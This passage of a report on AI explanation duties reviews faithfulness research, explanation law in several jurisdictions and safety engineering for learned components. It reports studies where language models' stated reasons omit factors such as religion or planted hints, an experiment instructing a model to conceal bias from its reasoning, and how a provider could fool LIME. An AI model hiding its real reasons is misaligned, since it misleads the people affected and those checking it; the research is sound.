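The usual argument is that explanations let people contest decisions, so requiring explanations protects people. For that to work, four things have to be true:

1. The explanation names the factors that produced the output.
2. The organisation that supplies it cannot easily make it name more acceptable ones.
3. The person who receives it can use it to tell a bad decision from a good one.
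4. Somebody with authority then has to reconsider the decision.

The duty to reconsider depends on the law. Researchers have tested the other premises, with mixed results.

### Do attributions name the real factors?

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. It also examined how practitioners settle such conflicts and found no principled procedure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) found that the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order of importance and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

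Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, like the two baselines above, so their results should be expected to differ. A difference reveals an unstable method only when the settings match. This is a fair defence for an engineer, who can look up the settings, but it does little for the applicant. The provider could still run six methods and send out the list of reasons least likely to bring a complaint, and every list would be the genuine output of a recognised method.

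An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin gives the example of a risk tool that uses only age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so a simple substitute model built on race could reproduce many of the tool's predictions. It would then wrongly suggest that the tool predicts an arrest because the person is black. She thinks this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS. The same correlation could also let the owner of a tool that does use race attribute its results to age and criminal history instead.

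### What written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning text looks like the explanation people want because it is fluent and specific to the case. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the kinds of decisions that explanation duties cover. Seven language models decided on job applications, loans and university admissions. Software generated pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, such as a name or a pronoun, and the researchers compared the models' decisions and reasons.

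In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision from rejection to approval. In its reasoning, the model treated the same ratio of debt to income as a decisive problem when it rejected the loan and a minor one when it approved it, and it mentioned religion in neither case. Over 2,500 loan applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Across the three tasks, such unmentioned factors moved acceptance rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and those concerning gender or race favoured women and minority groups. These effects are small for any one applicant, but a borrower who reads that the debt ratio was the problem will base the appeal on that ratio.

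In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave models a known reason to change their answers, then checked whether their explanations mentioned it. He put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with published parameters, first plainly and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. In 10,276 of the hinted runs, the model switched to the answer in the hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. A rougher keyword count found a mention in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Customers normally see the final answer, so an explanation copied from it would usually omit the cause even where the reasoning includes it.

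The exact rates are uncertain. On the same responses, one automatic judge classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful overall, and a second procedure classified 82.6% as faithful. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young measured 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had earlier found 39%. Young attributes the gap partly to his more explicit hints.

Tests that use planted hints are also designed to provoke unfaithful explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 deployed models and one baseline model without such hints, using 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both, comparing hemispheres in one case and arguing in the other that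 "south of" means little between continents. By strict criteria, the share of pairs with such systematic contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. The better models of that generation therefore rarely failed this way on plain factual questions. However, the test detects only contradictions, so it would miss an unmentioned influence that pushed both answers in a consistent direction.

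The best evidence in favour of such explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, such as a second patient who differs from the first in one or two respects. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, with other language models as the observers, and measured

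(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has cut their error rate from 30% to 21%, a reduction of 30%. The measured reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, including stronger ones.

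Yet 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped. An engineer who reads many explanations can tolerate some misleading ones, but a person contesting a decision has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

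Deliberate concealment is harder to catch. Arcuschin and colleagues also instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. By comparing paired applications, they detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%). An outsider who can run a system thousands of times therefore has a good chance of finding what its explanations hide, but an applicant with one rejection letter has almost no chance. Attribution methods can also be deceived. LIME, for example, tests a model on artificially altered inputs, so a dishonest provider could build a model that behaves differently when an input looks artificial.

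### Do people decide better with explanations?

Even a faithful explanation protects people only if it changes what someone does. Most experiments on this study operators, and the useful comparison is between people who see a prediction and people who see the same prediction with an explanation. Comparing people who get explanations with people who have no AI attributes the effect of the prediction to the explanation.

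In medicine, most of the improvement in clinicians' accuracy comes from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the image regions behind the prediction. The gain from highlighting was too small to distinguish from chance. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, predictions cut clinicians' average error in estimating the length of a pregnancy from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Explanations added no significant improvement, and their effect varied from one clinician to another.

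Explanations in prose can make people follow advice more often without making them better at judging it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups, but people who saw explanations followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. DHInsights (2026), a health technology site, reports a similar warning from an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, in which family doctors and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions.

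Other results are more encouraging. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) found that explanations improved performance among 4,302 laypeople who classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

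The radiology result is hard to interpret because asking the model for reasoning also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases with reasoning and 75% without. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every group, the reasoning had no significant effect, but this also removed the cases where reasoning had the most room to help. A regression that controlled for the AI's correctness still favoured the reasoning. The format also mattered. When the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 80% with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses.

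Two re-analyses suggest when explanations help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-examined two earlier experiments and found that explanations helped people spot deceptive writing but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because in that task the explanations added little to what people could already see. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found that explanations were associated with better joint results when people learned afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse results when they did not. Recruiters often lack this feedback because they seldom find out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

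Users' opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. In *GANterfactual*, people who saw LIME explanations of a medical system trusted it about as much as people who saw counterfactuals, although they understood it less. Clinicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* reported that attributions raised their trust more than counterfactuals or rules did. A provider that chose its explanations by satisfaction survey could therefore end up with the most persuasive ones.

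None of these experiments measures how many refused applicants get a wrong decision reversed on appeal. The evidence that explanations help people contest decisions is therefore weaker than their place in national strategies suggests. The case for explanations is most convincing for plain errors of fact. If a notice says that a missing certificate lowered the score, an applicant who has the certificate can prove the mistake without understanding the model, provided that the model did use that factor.

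### Rudin's case for readable models, and the replies

To avoid these problems, Rudin proposes using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. A readable model's explanation is faithful because it is the model itself. Her main example is a list of three rules that the CORELS learning algorithm derived from court data in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

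A defendant can check three rules against their own record, but checking COMPAS means checking more than 130 answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

The standard objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. The OECD's commentary on explainability allows for such a loss, and Phillips and colleagues note that researchers disagree about it. Rudin argues that there is often no such trade-off when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models revealed errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm could.

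She concedes that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but argues that designers can build in some readability without losing accuracy. Her paper predates the language models that now read whole CVs. She has little evidence on free text, and it is not obvious that a three-rule list could compete with those models there.

Another objection is that readable models take expertise and difficult computation to build. Rudin answers that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting, and CORELS needed under a minute for the Florida data. Companies also have little to sell if the product is three public rules, and Rudin thinks only policy can solve this problem. A further worry is that people will game a published model. She replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, as when somebody raises a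 credit score by becoming more creditworthy. That works better for credit than for hiring, where applicants can easily add the right words to a CV.

She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an unreadable model when an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable alternatives are. It is easier to defend because it settles the dispute over accuracy case by case and makes the organisation that wants the opaque model do the comparison.

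A provider of hiring tools could also combine the two approaches, using a language model to extract years of experience and certificates from each CV and a scorecard to rank the applicants. An applicant could then see exactly how her points add up and correct any fact the language model got wrong. She still could not learn why the language model misread her CV, and the scorecard would ignore everything about her that it does not list.

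## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The main explanation laws require somebody to give reasons, but they differ on who must give them, who receives them and what excuses a poor answer. None of them bans unreadable models, which Rudin would do for some high-stakes decisions.

### Explanations for deployers and supervisors

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to supply instructions. Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the instructions must cover the accuracy the provider measured, circumstances that could lower it, and any changes the provider planned in advance. They must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".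 The provider of the hiring tool must therefore tell the employer about any explanation function, but Article 13 does not clearly oblige it to build one.

Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in Chapter III, Section 3 of the Act. The employer's duty to explain a decision to the applicant is in Chapter IX, so a provider could argue that it need not supply everything the employer needs to give that explanation.

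Supervisors can also demand explanations. The EU's AI Office may order companies to retain documents about the systems it oversees and to give it access and explanations. Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers published guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. Friesen (2026) wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that the institutions had under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. E-23 covers statistical models as well as AI. It expects an institution to inventory its models and to document, validate and monitor each one in proportion to its risk. A supervisor can read a long technical file that would be useless to a customer, and E-23 gives a refused borrower no right to see any of it.

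### Explanations for the person affected

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers the uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. The postponement to December 2027 does not mention Article 86, but a deployer could object that the rules defining a high-risk system are postponed.

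The older European right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this category broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated* explains that, under the judgment, a credit score itself counts as the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, an employer that interviews only the ten applicants its software ranks highest could not easily avoid the GDPR by having a recruiter formally approve the list.

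If the recruiter reads every application and treats the ranking as one opinion among several, the GDPR right probably does not apply. Article 86 still can, because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output. Shortly before the Act's adoption, an AlgoSoc opinion piece questioned what a second right would add to the GDPR's, though it concluded that the new right could still be useful. This wider coverage resolves much of that doubt.

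The Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on automated decisions, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that this change appeared to have been dropped from an early compromise among member states. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected the Parliament's position in February, so the existing right remains in force.

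Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires an explanation plan. The science ministry's January 2026 guidelines divide the work between the developer and the business that offers the service, according to Eichen's article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The developer documents the system's operating principles and training data and builds in technical measures that make explanation possible. The business decides who receives an explanation, when, and what it contains, then publishes the main points and a way to request an explanation. Shin & Kim add that the published version may leave out trade secrets. The guidelines interpret the Act and create no further binding duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines on obligations*.

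Under South Korea's guidelines, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. Such a system needs no explanation plan, whereas in the EU Article 86 would still apply despite the human review. South Korea's data protection law separately lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has one of the most detailed lists of what an explanation must contain. A federal department must explain in plain language the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and how to interpret it, and the main factors behind the decision. At the two highest impact levels, the department must include this explanation with every refusal.

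American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

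In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, stated that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons for refusing credit. The bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and the bureau's November 2025 proposal to rewrite parts of Regulation B concerned discrimination rather than refusal notices.

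| Rule | Who explains | To whom | Content | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Accuracy, known risks, help with interpreting outputs | Explanation functions only "where applicable" |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | System's role and main elements of the decision | Gives way to equivalent EU rights |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation controlling the data | Person the data describe | Procedure and principles actually applied | Solely automated decisions; secrets weighed case by case |
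| South Korea, Article 34 | Developer and business using its AI | Mainly users | Outputs, main criteria, overview of training data | Technical feasibility |
| Canada's Directive | Federal department | Applicant or client | Role, data, criteria, output, principal factors | Government decisions only |
| US credit rules | Lender | Credit applicant | Specific principal reasons | Need not say how a factor counted |
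| Canada's E-23 | Bank or insurer | Supervisor | Documentation and validation of models | Proportionate to risk |

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, gives the fullest judicial account of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had used an automated system to rate her creditworthiness as insufficient.

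CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, claiming that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. It had told her, among other things, that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting". The information it gave her also indicated very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused.

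An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019, but the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the company had already done enough. CK went to court again. The court asked an expert what the company should disclose, and the expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's answer.

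The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The hiring tool's two-parameter formula might meet it, since an applicant could use it to work out her own score, but most people would learn nothing from a page of coefficients. The Court also held that a company must provide this explanation even when the processing is complex.

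Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to describe which of CK's data it had used and how it had arrived at the actual result. If that result differed from the one it had communicated, it had to explain the difference. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Vienna court still had to decide what was enough for CK, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and does not decide the dispute itself (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

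The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, so a plausible reason that played no part in the score would not satisfy the legal test. CK did not gain a general right to the formula or to other people's scores, though both would have helped her detect a false explanation. If a company objects that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret, but the Court ruled out this blanket exclusion.

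This division of labour is sensible, because a short explanation suits the applicant and a court can appoint an expert to check it against the full record. But it is also slow, and this dispute about €10 a month took more than five years to get from the Austrian ruling against the company to the judgment in Luxembourg.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the same standard should govern Article 86 of the AI Act. Both laws use the word "meaningful", and under both an explanation is of little use unless a person can act on it. BEUC also wants explanations to help people discover biased training data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to an authority. That is harder to derive from Article 86, which entitles people to an account of the system's role and the decision's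 main elements, not to an inspection of the system.

### A score made of thousands of weak signals

Explanation duties are commonly based on the assumption that a decision has a few main causes, but some scores have no such causes. American lenders must give the "principal" reasons, Article 86 requires the "main elements", and South Korea's guidelines refer to key criteria.

Suppose a lender's model adds up 2,000 signals, such as shopping categories, the applicant's type of phone and the hour the form arrived. An applicant falls 40 points short of the pass mark. The four most damaging signals lower her score by 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points, a total of 4.5. A notice listing those four would be true but would account for only about 11% of the shortfall. According to the American commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. That advice is sound for a scorecard with ten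 lines but less suited to a model with 2,000 signals.

The lender could group the signals instead. It might report that spending patterns lowered her score by 22 points, device data by 11 and employment history by 7. These figures account for the whole shortfall and show her that no change in one group alone would have been enough. But the lender chooses the groups, and it could put location records under "device data", where few people would look for them. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the person must be able to understand which personal data the company used, so a vague label should not be enough, but the judgment does not settle how finely the data must be divided.

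The American commentary lets a lender select reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The two methods can produce different reasons from the same score, as with the two baselines in the certificate example.

### A shortlist written by a language model

An employer might paste 200 CVs into a general-purpose language model and ask for the ten best candidates. It is then unclear who the provider is. Under the AI Act, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Eichen reports a similar rule in South Korea's guidelines, which treat anyone who builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as a developer. The employer could therefore have to document a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

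If asked why it left out applicant 57, the model would produce a fluent explanation. Tests by Arcuschin and colleagues showed that a model's stated reasons can omit a factor that changed the outcome. An explanation written afterwards is even less reliable, because it may have no connection with how the model produced the list. Sending it to the applicant unchecked would be a poor way to explain the procedure actually applied.

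To explain the system's role, the employer can report which model it gave the CVs to, what instructions it wrote, and whether anyone read the 190 CVs the model left out. To identify the main elements of the decision, it could use the kind of variation the Court described, by changing one fact in the applicant's CV and running the whole batch again. Language models often answer differently from one run to the next, so a single repetition proves little. Suppose the applicant made the list in three of ten runs with her real CV and in eight of ten with a certificate added. The employer would then have some evidence that the missing certificate counted against her. The method needs only access to the same model and the original batch of CVs.

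### Reasons from a model that no longer exists

In the hiring example, the February version of the tool gives 4.2 to the applicant with six years of experience and no certificate, below the employer's threshold of 5. In March the provider retrains the tool to score applicants at 0.9 × years of experience + 1.6 × certificate, and overwrites the February parameters. In April the applicant asks why she was rejected.

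The employer runs her application again and gets 5.4, enough for an interview. The employer cannot use the current tool to explain her rejection, because that tool would not have rejected her. CK was in a similar position, with favourable information but an unfavourable decision, and the Court required an explanation of any such difference.

A log helps only a little. If the employer recorded the score of 4.2 along with her data, anyone who knows the form of the formula can divide 4.2 by six and recover the value of a year's experience, 0.7. The value of a certificate can't be recovered, because she had none and so that parameter never affected her score. Nobody can now tell her whether a certificate would have got her an interview, which is probably the most useful thing she could learn. If the model had billions of parameters, one logged score would reveal almost nothing about it.

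If the law entitles her to an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and that procedure included the February parameters, then somebody has to keep those parameters for as long as she can demand the explanation. The Court did not explicitly require anyone to store them, but no one can reliably meet its standard without doing so.

The provider could generate an explanation for every applicant at the time of the decision and store only that. This would be much better than nothing and would be enough for a simple request, but not for a question that nobody thought of in February. A court would also have nothing to test the stored explanation against, and in CK's case the explanation itself was in dispute.

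Existing retention rules were not written with this problem in mind. The AI Act will require providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but CK's case lasted years. Providers must keep technical documentation available for ten years after a system enters the market, but they must also keep it up to date, and the retention articles do not mention superseded parameters. South Korea's five-year rule covers documents about safety measures. American lenders generally keep a consumer's application and the stated reasons for 25 months, but not necessarily the model. Canada's directive comes closest to addressing the problem, because departments must receive and safeguard every released version of the proprietary software they use. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but the order cannot restore data the provider has already erased.

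Keeping every version of a model takes up space and may preserve traces of personal data that somebody has asked to have erased, and the GDPR limits how long organisations may hold such data. These are reasonable arguments for a fixed retention period and restricted access. A harder problem is that the employer often does not have the model. Article 86 binds the deployer, so an employer that rents a tool needs a contract that requires the provider to keep each version or still be able to run it on request.

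### What "technically feasible" leaves of the duty

South Korea's Article 34 requires explanations only as far as they are technically feasible. The extent of this duty depends on whether feasibility is judged by the system a company uses or by what a competent developer could have built. Under the first reading, a company can reduce its duty by choosing a more opaque model. Under the second, it may have to show why it did not choose something easier to explain. The guidelines are closer to the second, stricter reading because they call for developers to implement measures that enable explainability, but they are not binding.

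Even on the looser reading, much of the duty remains. A business can always state the criteria it set, such as a threshold or the instructions in a prompt. It can describe the training data if it or its supplier kept records, and it can name the department that handles requests. It can usually also test how the output changes when one fact changes. The limit mainly excuses the business from explaining the model's internal reasons. A claim of infeasibility would be weak for the overwritten model, since the business could have saved the February parameters at the time.

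The business first judges what is feasible, and for now there is little to correct that judgement. Eichen says the ministry can still issue corrective orders during the grace period, but Shin & Kim say those orders are deferred along with investigations.

There are good reasons to limit the duty to explain to what is technically possible. A duty that nobody can fulfil encourages companies to invent explanations, which is easy with language models. A strict rule could also keep accurate but opaque systems out of healthcare or energy supply, which South Korea's Act also covers and where performance in tests may matter more than reasons. As methods improve, a limit tied to technology also lets the law demand more of companies without a new vote in parliament.

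Under EU data protection law, by contrast, complexity does not excuse a company from explaining a fully automated decision. If it cannot explain the decision, it has to find a way to do so or use a different system. This gives the company a reason to consider explanation before it buys a model. For decisions about people's jobs and credit, this seems the better rule, because models that are easier to explain are often available and the person refused is the one harmed by the lack of an explanation.

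A feasibility limit would do less harm if companies relying on it had to state what they could not explain and why. The Austrian court came close to this in 2019, when it found that Dun & Bradstreet should at least have given adequate reasons for being unable to provide the information. BEUC similarly proposes that refusals under Article 86 include reasons and be given within a short, fixed time.

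## Safety engineering and what machine learning does to its evidence

Engineers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants had methods for showing that a machine is safe long before machine learning, and AI safety laws borrow heavily from these methods. The methods have worked well. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal crash at the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets. But the methods require engineers to know what each component should do and to test whether it does it, and both are harder when a component has learned its behaviour from data.

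In safety engineering, safety means freedom from intolerable risk, and risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Both definitions are in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). No system is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable.

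A reliable system does its specified job consistently, a robust one keeps working when its inputs differ from those its designers used, and a secure one withstands deliberate attacks. Reliability does not guarantee safety. For example, a car that reliably brakes for every stop sign it sees, including signs meant for another road, is dangerous. An unreliable system may also pose little danger, as with a lift that never moves. Weak security or robustness becomes a safety problem when it can lead to harm.

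Harm traditionally means physical injury or damage to property or the environment. By that definition the hiring tool has no safety hazards, though it can do people serious wrong.

### The classical method, step by step

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car that has to stop at stop signs. Engineers would first define the car's intended use, including the roads, speeds, weather and light. All later evidence holds only within those limits.

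They then list the hazards. If the car misses a stop sign, it may enter a junction at speed. If it detects one that isn't there, it may brake suddenly and be hit from behind. It can also recognise a real sign but misjudge its location. On a motorway, for example, the car could stop on the main carriageway in response to a sign meant for vehicles taking the exit.

Next they rate each hazard by severity and likelihood and set a target. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car meets 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and that regulators would tolerate one missed sign per 100,000 miles, about what regulators expect of a careful human driver. The car may then miss at most one sign in 20,000. Many industries express such targets as safety integrity levels, from 1 to 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need level 1, while electronic flight controls need level 4, with more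 backup equipment and stricter testing.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, ranks safe design first among remedies, protective devices second and information for users last. An operator could remove the stop-sign hazard by choosing a route without junctions with stop signs. If that is impossible, engineers add barriers and fallbacks, such as a map of known signs or a rule that slows the car whenever the camera can't identify an object. A warning to passengers comes last because it works only if somebody notices it and reacts in time.

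Testing includes verification, which checks that the system meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks that those requirements make it fit for its purpose. A detector could pass every verification test and still cause a crash if its requirements were based on too short a braking distance. Engineers then set out the argument that the system is safe, with the supporting evidence, in a safety case.

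### A safety case for one function

Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres, a distance that depends on the car's top speed and worst braking performance. Fewer than 1% of frames may contain a false detection, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The developers translate these requirements into a score they can compute, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many false alarms it raises and how accurately it draws a box around each sign. The detector must reach it across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, brightness, obstruction and damage to the sign. A condensed safety case based on their example could look like this:

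| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects stop signs in time to stop safely on UK roads | This follows if all the claims below hold | The rows below |
| The requirements are strict enough | Engineers derived them from speed, braking and the number of frames the car needs | Hazard analysis, braking calculations, simulation |
| The training images represent UK roads | Developers removed German signs and added artificial images of heavy rain | Data log and checks of a sample of labels |
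| The model meets the requirements | A separate team tested it on images the developers had not used | Test results for each condition |
| The model copes with fog | Its score stays above 0.90 in any fog expected on these roads | Fog tests and a mathematical check on the test images |
| The model works in the car | The car's camera and computer behave like those used in testing | Tests of the complete vehicle |

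Laying out the argument this way helps a reviewer find its weak points. Suppose the camera records 60 frames as the car approaches each stop sign. A detector that misses three frames at every sign finds signs in 95% of frames, and the car still stops. Another detector might find 19 of every 20 signs in all 60 frames and miss the twentieth sign completely. It also scores 95% if the testers pool all the frames, but the car drives through one stop sign in 20. The evidence therefore has to include results for each sign as well as for each frame. TR 5469 notes more generally that a metric discards information and can hide safety problems.

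The reviewer might also question the camera, because in the example the training images came from a different camera than the one in the car. The developers argue that the two have the same resolution and comparable performance. This is an assumption that may be true, and a good safety case states it explicitly.

### What learned components break

A learned component has no complete specification. This was true of the hiring tool, which dealt with opinions about applicants, and it is also true of physical tasks that have right answers. People agree on what a stop sign is, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show one. Training examples take the place of the specification, and they can't include every sign in every light. The National Academies note that safety then depends on the model behaving smoothly between its examples, so that an image between two known cases gets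 a suitable answer. This is hard to ensure for some learning methods.

Rare inputs are a problem because training usually minimises the average error. Suppose fog appears in 1% of the training images, and a model gets half of the foggy images wrong but only 1% of the rest. Its overall error is only about 1.5%. In a valley where fog covers 20% of driving, the same model is wrong 10.8% of the time. Hospitals face the same problem when they use an imaging system trained on a different mix of patients.

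A model can also get the right answers for a bad reason, like the X-ray network that relied on the word "portable". Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing an irrelevant part of the image, such as the background, and checking whether the answer changes. Objects nobody has thought of are harder to prepare for. A model learns to represent only the differences that mattered in training, so it may not distinguish a new kind of object from familiar ones. Developers who collect examples of novel objects for testing will usually want to train on them, which makes the objects no longer new to the model.

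Failures are also hard to trace. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a learned model with a program that sorts numbers. If the sorting program gives a wrong answer, its code contains a bug, which a programmer can find and fix. A learned model's accuracy is a proportion of correct answers, so some wrong answers are expected and may have no single cause. Developers can add training examples like the failed case, but TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk can disturb the model's protection against another. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually keep protective measures separate so that they can test each one alone.

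The National Academies illustrate the gap between machine learning and safety engineering by comparing 97% accuracy, the best score they cite on a well-known image benchmark, with a common safety target of one error in a billion. The comparison is rough because benchmark accuracy is per image, while safety targets are often per hour of operation. Their account also stops at the end of 2024, and models have improved since. But even a model with a hundredth of that 3% error rate would be far from the target.

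Engineers therefore treat the model as an unreliable part and try to build a safe system around it. If six sensors, including a camera and a radar, each missed an obstacle 3% of the time and failed independently, all six would miss it less than once in a billion times (0.03⁶). Real sensors do not fail independently, since heavy snow can blind several at once. A better design also lets the system act on its own uncertainty, for instance by slowing down for a closer look. This requires its stated confidence to be accurate, so that when it reports 99% confidence in where a pedestrian is heading, it is right 99% of the time.

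### How the standards respond

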